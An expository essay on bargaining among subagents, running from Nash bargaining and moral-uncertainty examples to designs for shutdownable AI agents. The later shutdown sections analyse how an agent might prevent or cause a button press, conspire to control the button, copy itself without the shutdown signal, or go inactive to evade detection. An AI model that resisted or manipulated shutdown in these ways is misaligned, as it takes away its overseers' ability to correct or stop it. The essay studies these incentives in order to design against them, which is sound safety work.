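The only rule that meets all four conditions chooses the outcome with the largest product of the members' gains over the disagreement point. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) also derived a solution from a model of the negotiation, without relying on such conditions.

Suppose David and John's pizza starts as anchovy 80% of the time and John always gives up his veto. If David loses his veto with probability d, he gains 0.4 − 0.8d from the contract and John gains 1.6d − 0.2. The product of their gains is largest when d is 5/16, which gives David a gain of 0.15 and John a gain of 0.3. John's larger number doesn't mean he got the better deal, because multiplying his utilities by ten would multiply his gain by ten without changing the contract they sign.

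Suppose the agent with the committee of A, B and C may take only one action but can use a lottery to choose it. If it takes P with probability p and Q otherwise, A gets 9p − 3 on average, B gets 5 − 7p, and C gets 1 in either case. The product is largest when p is 11/21, which gives average payoffs of (12/7, 4/3, 1). R gives each member 1, so A and B do better under the lottery and C does equally well. B would veto P and A would veto Q, but both accept the lottery. They have to accept it before the draw and give up the right to veto the result, because one of them is certain to dislike it.

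If the members can also pay each other, the agent takes P, which has the largest total. For a fixed total, the product is largest when everyone gains the same amount, so each member gains 5/3. A pays 11/3 to B and 2/3 to C. C gets a payment even though P does it no harm, because P requires C's agreement as much as B's. With transferable utility, the solution picks the same action as a rule that maximizes the total, but it also divides the gains.

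A change of units shows why the product is natural to maximize. If A's payoffs are measured in units of 12/7 and B's in units of 4/3, P is worth 3.5 to A and −1.5 to B, and Q is worth −1.75 to A and 3.75 to B. In these units, the two members' payoffs add up to 2 under P, Q and every lottery between them, and the Nash solution splits that total equally, giving each member 1. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, points out that there are always units in which the Nash solution maximizes both the members' average payoff and the payoff of the member who gets least.

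A designer who wants some members to count for more can raise each member's gain to the power of that member's weight before multiplying. C's weight doesn't affect the lottery between P and Q, so the table shows only the relative weights of A and B.

| A's weight | B's weight | Probability of P | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 37% | 0.34 | 2.40 |
| 50% | 50% | 52% | 1.71 | 1.33 |
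| 90% | 10% | 68% | 3.09 | 0.27 |

Maximizing a weighted sum instead selects P for certain if A's weight is above 7/16 and Q for certain if it is below, so a tiny change in the weights can move B's payoff from 5 to −2. With weights of exactly 7/16 and 9/16, every lottery between P and Q ties. Under the weighted product, the outcome changes gradually with the weights, and no weights can take a member below its disagreement payoff.

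### Parts of one person

Garrabrant uses the weighted product to describe a single agent whose parts want different things. He calls this geometric rationality, because the weighted product is a geometric average of the parts' expected utilities.

In his example, two thirds of you wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. Suppose there are five equally likely kinds of world, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour's work is five times as likely to save world 5 as world 1. The world-saving part then does better by concentrating its effort where it has most influence than by taking two thirds of your time in every world. Maximizing the weighted product means playing games all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and working all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5.

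Both parts gain from this policy. Games take up 40% of your time on average instead of 33%, and you achieve 80% of the possible world-saving instead of 67%.

Garrabrant thinks this answer is unfair to the part that likes games. Someone who wants to play a game tonight gets nothing from the thought that they would be playing if the world were different. So he treats the desire to play in each world as a separate part with a fifteenth of the total weight, and repeats the calculation.

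| World | Time spent working, one part for games | Time spent working, five parts for games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% |

You achieve 67% of the possible world-saving, the same as with a fixed split, and spend about 46% of your time on games. But the part that wants games in world 5 gets only 20% of the time there, instead of the third it would get under a fixed split. It can't object, because the disagreement point in this example is no games at all. If failing to agree meant going back to the fixed split, the parts in worlds 4 and 5 would both veto the policy.

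The two columns also show that the result depends on who counts as a member. A committee's designer has to decide, for instance, whether to include one safety member for all situations or a separate one for each.

### Rejecting the independence axiom

Geometric rationality conflicts with the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, in which a rational agent maximizes the expected value of a single utility function. One of that theory's assumptions, the independence axiom, is that if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when a coin toss may replace both with the same third option.

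Garrabrant rejects the axiom using the example of a married couple. Alice prefers to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if those were the only choices, they would move to Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. He would like living there far more than in either city, and Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job. Since Bob will probably do very well under this agreement, they also agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it.

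Suppose, for example, that Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 1, 3 and 10 to Bob, and 2, 1 and 1 to Alice, compared with failing to agree. The product of their gains is 3 for Boston and 2 for Atlanta, so they prefer Boston to Atlanta. With the possible job included, the policy that ends in Boston gives Bob 8.6 and Alice 1, for a product of 8.6. The policy that ends in Atlanta gives them 8.2 and 1.2, for a product of about 9.8, so the chance of California reverses their preference between the other two cities.

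Someone might try to exploit the couple by waiting until Bob misses out on the job and then charging them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because Bob accepted Atlanta as part of the deal that gave him a good chance of California. The couple avoids being exploited by keeping to its original policy, much as A has to let Q through after the agent has taken P.

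One participant in the discussion objected that Bob still wants to live in Boston and is only keeping a promise, and added that if Bob could pay Alice to move to Boston, both might prefer that to Atlanta. Garrabrant agreed that a couple who could transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximize the sum of their utilities and make a payment, but said he had chosen a decision too big for compensation to be easy. Another participant would keep the axiom and treat "Atlanta after missing out on California" as a different outcome from plain Atlanta. An ordinary utility function can then describe the couple, but it has to depend on what might have happened.

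A further reply comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If each member of a group maximizes expected utility, the group does so too, and the group follows its members whenever they all agree, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The Nash product isn't such a sum, so a committee that uses it can't maximize expected utility. For example, the committee strictly prefers the lottery between P and Q to both P and Q, while an expected utility maximizer never ranks a lottery above all of its prizes.

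One participant concluded that a rule like Garrabrant's may be a sensible way for people to decide things together, but that nobody should call the results the group's preferences. Garrabrant asked why Bob could have preferences if the couple couldn't. An AI designer's practical concern is whether the agent will keep to its policy. An agent that forgets the bargain and recalculates at each step would take the penny trade, and members who foresaw this would have little reason to make concessions.

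### Bargaining among moral theories

Lloyd lets moral theories own property and trade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have suggested that the theories should act more like delegates in a parliament, who bargain and vote. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt develop the bargaining part of this idea in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019). Each theory is a member, weighted by the person's credence in it. The Nash product needs no common unit of moral value, and splitting one theory into two identical theories with half the credence each doesn't change the result.

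Their example of Jenny shows why bargaining over a whole policy matters. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate a budget to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, which gives most weight to the donation, and a common-sense theory, which gives most weight to not killing.

| Jenny's choice | Value to the utilitarian theory | Value to the common-sense theory |
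|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny tosses a fair coin for each one, and both theories get 0 on average. If they bargain over both decisions together, each concedes the decision in which it has less at stake, and both get 9.

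Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a problem for the approach. Nobody can bargain over every decision of a lifetime at once, and any smaller grouping of decisions is somewhat arbitrary but affects the answer. A weighted sum avoids the problem as long as the theories agree that the decisions don't affect each other. A committee of subagents has the same difficulty. It gains most by bargaining over all its decisions together, but then it has to list them in advance and estimate how often each will come up.

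Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also discuss James, who can't decide whether to give to a charity that fights poverty or one that helps animals. If the disagreement point is the worst available result for each theory, he maximizes the product by dividing his money in proportion to his credences, and many people in his position feel drawn to splitting. But the product depends only on each theory's average payoff, so a weighted coin toss for the whole sum scores just as highly. They doubt that people who want to split the money would be equally happy to toss a coin for it.

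The Nash solution therefore protects committee members on average, but not in every case. The lottery between P and Q leaves B with −2 more than half the time. If B's job is to prevent an irreversible accident, an average gain of 4/3 may not be the protection the designer intended. B would refuse the lottery if its utility function gave the accident a low enough value.

The disagreement point is harder to choose for moral theories than for people, since there is no real negotiation between theories that could break down. One approach is to use the worst available result for each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt warn that a useless option can then affect the outcome. In their example, Abdullah must choose between four grant applications and is unsure whether animals matter morally.

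| Application | Value if animals matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiment, but including it among the options changes the outcome. If Abdullah has equal credence in both theories and leaves the experiment out, the disagreement point is (10, 0) and the product is highest for eradicating the disease. If he includes it, the disagreement point falls to (−50, 0) and the product is highest for the cash transfers. The theory on which animals matter then has much more to lose from disagreement, so it ends up with less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst results only from options that no other option beats for both theories.

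The same effect can give a very unlikely theory control. Suppose a person has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another, and the theories rank two options in opposite orders. Each theory gives its higher-ranked option a value of 1 and the other a value of 0. If both theories give disagreement a value of 0, the bargain selects the unlikely theory's higher-ranked option 1% of the time. If the likely theory instead gives disagreement a value below −99, the bargain selects that option every time.

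In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than a weighted sum that puts theories on a common scale by comparing how widely their values spread. In the published version (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024), they call the choice between the two methods an open question.

### Coalitions that stay coalitions

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that a theory of agents should allow their parts to keep separate interests. He calls this coalitional agency. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much they get, merging into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the higher weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets the cake, and the slightest incentive could make it take everything from one of them.

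Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose utility function the merged agent will have, but the loser would want to back out. Ngo prefers a procedure that each of them does best by following, such as having one cut a cake and the other choose. He also thinks that members should bargain over procedures instead of outcomes, because they can't foresee every decision. His rough design uses prediction markets to combine the members' beliefs, auctions to select plans, and votes to settle what the agent values.

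A commenter objected that if Alice, in the cake example, values every slice equally, she should welcome an agent that gives all the cake to whichever of the two people is cheaper to supply. Before they know who that will be, both can expect more cake than they would get from an even split.

Another commenter objected more generally that two AIs that merge should end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither can do better without the other doing worse. Otherwise, a different merger would suit both better. When lotteries are available, every point on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the AIs' utilities. The AIs should therefore merge into an agent that maximizes such a sum, using a coin toss to break ties.

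This is mathematically correct, as A and B illustrate. Their solution lies on the frontier and maximizes the weighted sum, with weights of 7/16 and 9/16, but P and Q tie with it, so the agent still has to follow the agreed lottery. Ngo's answer is about trust. A marriage might reach the frontier if one spouse made all the decisions and took full account of the other's wishes, but few people would hand over that much power. Instead, each spouse keeps some control and accepts that their decisions will sometimes clash.

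The second commenter suggested that two AIs could solve this by jointly building a successor and inspecting its code. Ngo replied that this works only if the code contains a readable utility function, and a neural network may not contain one. Even then, an AI might claim to get very angry without cake and then rewrite itself to make the claim true, so that it could demand more. The commenter thought each AI might work out the other's original goals from records of its training, but Ngo doubted that an AI could reliably detect deception by another AI as intelligent as itself.

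### When every member gains from pooling

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) analyze mathematically when parts benefit from combining. They represent each part by the probabilities it gives to a set of outcomes, and treat those probabilities as both its predictions and its goals. A pool combines the parts' probabilities into one set for the whole agent. A linear pool takes their weighted average, while a logarithmic pool takes their weighted geometric average and rescales the results to add up to one.

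A member's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. Its gain is its average utility under the pool's probabilities minus its average utility under its own. A member therefore gains if the combined agent is more likely than the member alone to produce what the member considered likely.

The following example has two members with a shared favourite among three outcomes.

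| | Outcome X | Outcome Y | Outcome Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| Member 2 | 70% | 0.1% | 29.9% |
| Linear pool | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Logarithmic pool | 95.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Alone, each member has an average utility of −0.62. The logarithmic pool raises this to −0.53 for both, because each member gives almost no probability to the other's second choice, which shifts probability towards X. The linear pool lowers the average utility to −1.47 for both, because each now faces a 15% chance of the outcome it considered almost impossible.

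Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that a linear pool can never make one member better off without making another worse off. A linear pool is equivalent to drawing a member at random and letting it decide, which can be very bad for the others. A logarithmic pool can make every member strictly better off, but only if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, the pooled probability lies between the members' own probabilities. If two members favour the same outcome, the more confident one is worse off, and if they favour different outcomes, both are worse off.

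Even with three or more outcomes, some groups have no weights under which every member gains. A member that is itself made of subagents can also gain from joining a pool while one of its own subagents loses.

These gains differ from gains from bargaining over actions because A, B and C compare a policy with the default action, while a pooled member compares the pool with its own uncertain predictions. Members 1 and 2 want X to be certain, and they gain because they started with only a 70% chance of it. The model has no default action, veto or side payment, so a member that loses cannot refuse. Both a logarithmic pool and the Nash solution multiply, but the pool multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome, while the Nash solution multiplies their average gains from a policy.

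### Threats and demands

Abdullah's rat experiment changed the result by accident. A member that can influence what happens after a disagreement may change it on purpose.

Suppose A, B and C can make payments, and the Nash solution gives them 5/3 each. Now B finds a way to make failure more costly, so that the disagreement point becomes (−3, −1, 0). P still produces a total of 5, which is 9 more than the members would get without agreement, so each gains 3 and they end up with (0, 2, 3). B raises its payoff by a third of a unit with a threat that would also hurt B if carried out. A loses its whole share, and C, which did nothing, gains more than B.

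A fixed default prevents this as long as no member can affect how good or bad it is. Doing nothing can fail this condition, because its consequences depend on what the agent did before. A member that expects to bargain next week could use this week's decisions to ensure that doing nothing would hurt the others. Since every member has a veto, the others can block this if they recognize it.

Members can also use the veto itself as a threat. A two-member design for an AI that can be switched off was meant to give most of the bargaining power to the member that pursues the task. A participant in the discussion objected that this can't be done while each member has a veto, because whatever weights the designer chooses, a member can demand an equal share and threaten to veto everything until it gets one.

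With weights of 90% and 10%, A gets 3.09 on average from the lottery and B gets 0.27. If B could commit to rejecting anything below 4/3, A would do better to accept 12/7 than to get nothing. But A could just as well commit to rejecting anything below 3.09, and if both made these commitments, the agent would take the default.

The objection is strongest where members can make commitments and negotiate freely. A designer can weaken it by having the agent calculate the weighted solution and put it to a single, final vote. A member that cares only about the outcome of that vote will then accept any gain over the default. If similar votes recur, a member may reject a small gain now to get better offers later, so whether the weights hold depends on the procedure that enforces them.

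Some solutions take threats into account from the start. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2013) study games between two players who know each other's payoffs and can make side payments. They show that the major solutions with variable threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, all give the same answer in these games. Kalai and Kalai call this answer the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

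The calculation for it splits every pair of payoffs (a, b) into a shared part, which gives each player (a + b)/2, and a competitive part, which gives the first player (a − b)/2 and takes the same amount from the second. The players choose the actions that maximize the shared part. They then adjust the equal split by the amount the first player could secure if they played the competitive part as a zero-sum game.

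In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, a player can give up $1 to bring the other player $101. Acting gives the largest total, $100, so the shared part is $50 each. In the contest, the first player would refuse to act, so the adjustment is zero. The coco value is therefore $50 each, which the players can reach if the second pays the first $51 to act.

The coco value also rewards the ability to do harm. Suppose A will receive 4 and B nothing, but B can do damage that would leave A with −2 and B with −1. The shared part is 2 each. In the contest, B would choose the damage because it leaves A 1 behind B instead of 4 ahead. A's adjustment is half that difference, −0.5, so A ends up with 1.5 and B with 2.5. Without the ability to do damage, B would have received nothing. A designer who settled disputes by the coco value would therefore give subagents a reason to acquire such abilities. The value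 is also difficult to extend beyond two players, so it offers less guidance for a committee like that of A, B and C.

### Making failure less costly

Bargaining can also fail because each side makes a demand it can't take back. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If neither can check the other's commitment in time, they end up in a conflict that both would have made concessions to avoid.

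The group's proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. It changes how the parties bargain so that nobody ends up worse off, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines it for players who act through computer programs. The improvement replaces each set of programs with one that gives every player at least as much, and at least one of these replacements gives some player more.

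For example, the parties could agree to simulate a war whenever their demands conflict, and to honour the result instead of fighting. Another method is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about slightly more than its real goal. Anyone who wants to threaten the AI will then threaten the surrogate goal, and carrying out the threat won't harm the real one. Either method can help even if the parties disagree about what division is fair, whereas to use the Nash solution or one of its rivals, they would have to agree on which one.

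A committee could use a version of this. Suppose the designer replaces the default with R as the fallback if A, B and C fail to agree. R gives everyone 1, so failure is less harmful. But the change also raises the disagreement point for A and B from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the Nash solution between them then gives P a probability of 32/63 instead of 33/63. A's average falls by 1/7 and B's rises by 1/9, so A has a reason to oppose the new fallback. A safe Pareto improvement would keep R as the fallback but have the members bargain as if failure still led to the default.

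The members may find it hard to keep to that. Once failure is less harmful, each has a reason to demand more, and the others may refuse to take part if they expect that. The Center on Long-Term Risk is therefore looking for conditions under which a party's demands stay the same whether or not the other side joins the arrangement. Existing results show that each party will want to join if they make their commitments simultaneously, hold certain beliefs about those who stay out, and can verify how the others would have behaved in different circumstances. The group is studying which of these assumptions are necessary. A designer who writes all the subagents could probably guarantee simultaneous commitments and verification more easily than rival AI companies could.

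### A procedure for two members without payments

The Nash solution requires someone to know the members' utilities. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) describes a procedure for two parties that uses no payments and works even if the person who sets it up knows nothing about the parties' preferences. One party offers a set of outcomes. The other either picks an outcome from the set or rejects it and offers a different set, which must be at least as large. The first party then has to pick from the new set.

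The size rule discourages greedy offers. Suppose A and B have to agree on the probability of taking P instead of Q. If A offers only probabilities above 0.6, B can reject this and reply with everything from 0 to 0.4, and the best A can do is pick 0.4. A does better by offering everything from 0.5 to 1, because B then picks 0.5. Each gets 1.5 on average, close to the Nash solution of 12/7 and 4/3.

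Echenique and Núñez prove that, under mild conditions, two parties who reason correctly about each other's next move always reach a compromise of this kind. A party's satisfaction with an outcome is the share of all possible outcomes that the party likes no better, and the compromise makes the less satisfied party as satisfied as possible. The compromise therefore depends on which outcomes are listed and what share of the list each kind makes up, so whoever draws up the list can influence it.

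The procedure also has no default, so neither party can refuse to choose. If A and B were bargaining only over the probability that the agent takes P instead of doing nothing, they would again settle on one half. A would get 3 on average and B would get −1, a loss that B's veto would have prevented.

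## Trade between a task subagent and a shutdown subagent

The most detailed arguments about vetoes and trade inside an AI concern agents that people can switch off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) requires such an agent to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not to try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. A program that never does anything leaves the button alone but is useless, and one that pursues a goal well has a reason to stay switched on, since it can rarely achieve the goal after shutdown.

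Thornley proves three theorems about the conflict. An agent that can influence the button will try to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. And an agent patient enough to be useful will accept losses now to influence a later press. The more patient it is, the greater the losses it will accept.

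Suppose an agent with complete preferences prefers a long run in which it earns $2 to one in which it earns $1, and can also choose a short run that ends in early shutdown. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the short run, which gives it a reason to prevent the shutdown. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 run, which gives it a reason to cause the shutdown. Only an agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference in both comparisons. A committee whose members have vetoes has incomplete preferences, as long as the members don't trade their vetoes away.

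### Two members who bet on the button

In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell proposed a committee of a task subagent and a shutdown subagent, each with a veto, for a simple version of the shutdown problem. The agent acts once, someone presses the shutdown button or doesn't, and then the agent acts again. The two subagents can make binding contracts with each other.

The subagents plan using unusual assumptions about the button. The task subagent assumes that something outside the world will keep it unpressed whatever the agent does, while the shutdown subagent assumes that something outside the world will press it. In the notation of causal modelling, they maximize E[u₁ | do(unpressed)] and E[u₂ | do(pressed)] respectively, where "do" stands for an intervention that cuts the button off from its usual causes. Learning that nobody had pressed the button would be different, because it would also be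 evidence about other things, such as how satisfied the operators are.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that the subagents will bet all their later influence on whether the button is pressed. Suppose that working in the second step is worth 10 to the task subagent and 0 to the shutdown subagent, that shutting down is worth 0 to the task subagent and 10 to the shutdown subagent, and that the default is worth 2 to each. The subagents agree that the agent will shut down if the button is pressed and work otherwise. Each expects 10 from this agreement, because the task subagent is certain that the button won't be pressed and the shutdown subagent is certain that it will be. Neither needs a side payment, since each gives up control only in a case that it treats as impossible.

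They also claim that the agent's first action will keep its options open, because that action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. For example, the shutdown subagent would veto building a second AI that did the task and refused to shut down. They are least confident in their final claim, that the agent won't try to influence the button because neither subagent believes any action can affect it.

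One participant in the discussion worried that the agent might copy itself and leave out the part that carries the button's signal. The reply was that both subagents want an accurate signal, because each is sure the button's true state will favour it, so a false reading could only reduce its control.

Two subagents are not enough for a longer period. Another participant pointed out that if the subagents settle their bet after one step and nobody has pressed the button, the task subagent will control everything from then on and eventually destroy the button. Wentworth and Lorell's longer version has one subagent for each moment when someone might first press the button, and one for the possibility that nobody ever does.

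### What the design leaves open

Wentworth and Lorell would like the task subagent to have most of the bargaining power, so that people can watch the agent at work while keeping the option of stopping it. The subagents have little to bargain over in the second step, because each gets full control in the case it considers certain. Bargaining power matters for the first action, which affects both subagents. Wentworth expects them to end up acting like a single expected utility maximizer whose probability of a button press reflects their bargaining power rather than the evidence. If the utilities are suitably scaled and the task subagent has 90% of the power, the agent would plan as if the chance of a press were 10%, regardless of what its operators were about to do.

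Thornley objected that each member has to be badly mistaken about the chance of shutdown. Such mistakes may be hard to maintain and may distort the members' other beliefs. Wentworth agreed that this was a drawback. The mistakes may cause the agent to lose money to outsiders, because it will bet that the state of the button has nothing to do with whether a person presses it. One suggested remedy is to add a third member that has accurate beliefs and tries to profit from the committee's internal bets, but nobody has established whether that member would bring back an incentive to influence the button.

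The design also gives the agent no reason to look after the button or the people who use it. The shutdown subagent would not veto the button's removal, since it is certain that the button will be pressed. Wentworth and Lorell hope that the task subagent won't bother to remove a button it expects nobody to press. They set aside other problems, including how to write the two utility functions, ensure that both subagents identify the button correctly, and stop either subagent from escaping the voting procedure.

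### Whether the vetoes block investment

Thornley's other objection is that a single subagent's veto can block a worthwhile long-term investment. Suppose the default action gives the agent payoffs of ⟨0, 0, 0, …⟩ at successive steps, while an investment gives ⟨−1, 10, 10, …⟩ as long as the agent keeps running. If early shutdown is unlikely, the operators will want the agent to invest. But a subagent that is certain of shutdown at the second step compares −1 with 0 and vetoes the investment.

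Wentworth replied that the answer depends on the shutdown subagent's utility function, which doesn't have to count the task's gains and losses. If that subagent cares only about shutting down properly, an early loss of money doesn't matter to it. This answers the objection for the two-subagent design, as long as the investment doesn't use up anything needed for a proper shutdown.

The reply works less well if each possible shutdown time has its own member, who cares about the task's results up to that time. The member that expects shutdown at the second step then loses 1 from the investment, while the member that expects it at the third step gains 9 and the next one gains 19, so a single veto blocks an investment that nearly every member wants.

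The members could get around this by combining the investment with their bets in one contract. The reluctant member cares about what the agent does if someone presses the button at the second step. The others consider that impossible, so they will promise the reluctant member as much influence over the agent as it wants in that case. It will sign if the promised influence is worth at least 1 more to it than the default. But an agent about to shut down may have little left to offer.

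A participant in the discussion suggested giving the shutdown subagent more to gain. By default the agent would do nothing, but it could also do nothing and give the shutdown subagent one unit of reward. The task subagent could then promise to allow this second option after a button press if the shutdown subagent agreed to its plans.

The obvious flaw in making the default "do nothing" is that the shutdown subagent would be perfectly content with it, and the reward would prevent this. The reward works like a side payment from the designer, since the task subagent gives up nothing it expects to have. The size of the reward limits what the task subagent can get in exchange. With a reward of 1, the shutdown subagent will accept a first action that harms it by up to 1 unit. If the designer raises the reward to 20 to allow more investment, the shutdown subagent will also accept anything else it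 considers less than 20 units of harm.

### Nash bargaining with ordinary beliefs

Wentworth and Lorell don't specify how the subagents should bargain. In *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, A.H. (2024) tried maximizing the product of the subagents' utilities, with ordinary beliefs about the button. The task subagent's utility depends only on the agent's two actions. The shutdown subagent gets a high value if the agent shuts down after a press, 0 if it fails to, and a fixed value if nobody presses the button.

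The agent will obey a press, because any plan that ignores one has a product of 0, however much it achieves for the task. (This assumes that shutting down still leaves the task subagent with more than 0.) But before anyone decides whether to press the button, the agent compares the product it can get after a press with the product it can get without one. There are three cases:

- If the product is higher after a press, the agent will sacrifice some of its task to make a press more likely.
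- If the product is higher without a press, the agent will sacrifice some of its task to make a press less likely.
- If the two products are equal, the agent has no reason to influence the button.

Suppose finishing the work is worth 0.9 to the task subagent and stopping halfway is worth 0.6. A proper shutdown is worth 1 to the shutdown subagent, the chance of a button press is one half, and making a press certain or impossible reduces the task subagent's value by 0.02. The table shows the expected product for different values the shutdown subagent might place on an unpressed button.

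| Value of an unpressed button | Leave the button alone | Cause a press | Prevent a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.525 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.587 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The agent leaves the button alone only when the value is 2/3, which makes the two products equal. If finishing the work were worth 0.8, the value would have to be 3/4. A designer could keep adjusting the utilities to preserve the balance, but A.H. notes that this approach, known as utility indifference, has its own problems.

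A.H. multiplies the utilities in each outcome and then takes the average, whereas the Nash solution multiplies the members' average gains. Both methods lead to the same choice in every row of the table, but the Nash solution makes the balanced case less secure. If the chance of a press began at 10%, the agent would sacrifice up to about 0.019 of its task to raise that chance to 50%.

Wentworth answered that the main thing missing was the counterfactual assumption. If the task subagent treats the button as certainly unpressed and the shutdown subagent treats it as certainly pressed, the product is 0.9 for leaving the button alone and 0.88 for interfering in either direction. A.H. had already acknowledged that the two approaches differed and hadn't offered the result as a refutation.

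The same distinction came up in an exchange about Wentworth and Lorell's own design. A participant imagined three equally likely cases: someone presses the button, nobody presses it, or the agent gains control of it. The third case is worth 6 to the task subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent, and the other two are worth 0 to both.

If each subagent averages only over the cases that match its assumption, the two will conspire to influence the button by agreeing that an agent in control of it should leave it unpressed. Compared with an agreement to press, this raises the task subagent's average over cases with an unpressed button from 0 to 3, and the shutdown subagent's average over cases with a pressed button from −3 to 0.

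Under the "do" assumption, neither member believes that the agent could ever control the button, so both average over all three cases. They get 2 and −2 whatever they agree to, so the conspiracy gains them nothing. The participant accepted this answer but worried that the members might want to lock the button in a vault where nobody can interfere with the reading, since both have bet heavily on it and neither is concerned about a person pressing it.

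### Whether the members would trade the gap away

Thornley's own approach relies on incomplete preferences instead of mistaken beliefs. The agent has a preferential gap between outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times. Wentworth agrees that the desired behaviour requires such a gap. A shutdownable agent should give up resources to get better results among outcomes where the shutdown button is pressed, and among outcomes where it isn't, but never to change whether it is pressed. He doubts, however, that the gap will last.

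Wentworth applied the contract argument of *Why Not Subagents?* to the shutdown button by imagining two subagents. One ranks the outcomes in which the button is pressed and considers all other outcomes equally bad, while the other ranks the outcomes in which it is not pressed and considers the rest equally bad. The two could agree to cause a press in some situations and prevent it in others.

Suppose that two situations are equally likely. In situation 1, a press is worth 9 to the shutdown subagent, and no press is worth 1 to the task subagent. In situation 2, a press is worth 1 to the shutdown subagent, and no press is worth 9 to the task subagent. If people press the button half the time in each situation, both subagents average 2.5. If the agent instead causes a press in situation 1 and prevents one in situation 2, both average 4.5. The overall chance of a press is still one half, just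 as David and John's contract left the chance of anchovy unchanged, but the agent now decides when it shuts down.

Sami Petersen's theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* are the main formal evidence that a preferential gap can last without leading the agent into dominated strategies. The theorems hold even if the agent's preferences aren't transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference.

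The theorems cover agents that plan in different ways. For an agent that makes a new plan at every step, they also require that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A shutdown button can easily violate this condition, because operators may decide whether to press it based on what they predict the agent will do next. The result still holds for an agent that works backwards from the final step and uses Petersen's choice rule.

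A critic replied with a case not covered by Petersen's limits on how far preferences fill in over time. An agent must choose between A and B, and if it chooses B, it can later exchange B for A+, an improved version of A. It can't rank B against A or A+. An agent that foresees the exchange has to choose B, because choosing A would give up a sure improvement. If A is running now, B is being switched off, and A+ is running later in better conditions, the agent will arrange its own shutdown. The critic's example was an agent that goes inactive to avoid detection, after arranging to start again later.

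Petersen answered that the agent may still end up with either A+ or B, so it has no reason to shift probability from one to the other. The critic's point was that the agent must still choose B over A at the start, which already influences the button. Both are right about the example, but Petersen's theorems concern which final outcomes remain acceptable, while a shutdownable agent must also avoid influencing the button on the way to those outcomes.

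Wentworth also disagrees with Thornley and Petersen about what an agent with a gap should do. Wentworth takes a missing preference to mean that the agent won't give up either option for the other. The critic argued that, on this reading, an agent that starts with an unpressed button will steer towards the best outcome in which the button stays unpressed, even if it has to stop someone from pressing it. Thornley and Petersen take a missing preference to mean that the agent may choose either option. But an agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would sometimes resist.

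A preference gap is therefore not enough by itself, and Thornley's proposal adds further rules. Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent following all of them would behave. Petersen also thought the main initial obstacle to building such an agent out of actual subagents was that they might collude, although the theorems don't require subagents.

### POST-agency

Thornley sets out the additional rules in his proposal for POST-agents, named after their "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a whole course of events, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent is never certain when it will be shut down, so every length remains possible whatever the agent does. Its actions only change how likely each length is and what happens before shutdown.

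Thornley then adds a principle he calls Neutrality, which he illustrates with free ice cream. A wheel decides your flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours, so you won't pay the seller a dollar to make one of them more likely. A POST-agent likewise has no preference between different lengths, so it won't give anything up to make one length more likely.

A neutral agent chooses one option over another if the first is better given at least one possible shutdown time and at least as good given all the others. We can think of this as a unanimity rule among subagents, one for each possible shutdown time. Each subagent judges every option as if shutdown were certain to come at its time, and the agent takes any Pareto improvement.

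Thornley's example is an agent that only wants to make paperclips and can either allow or resist shutdown.

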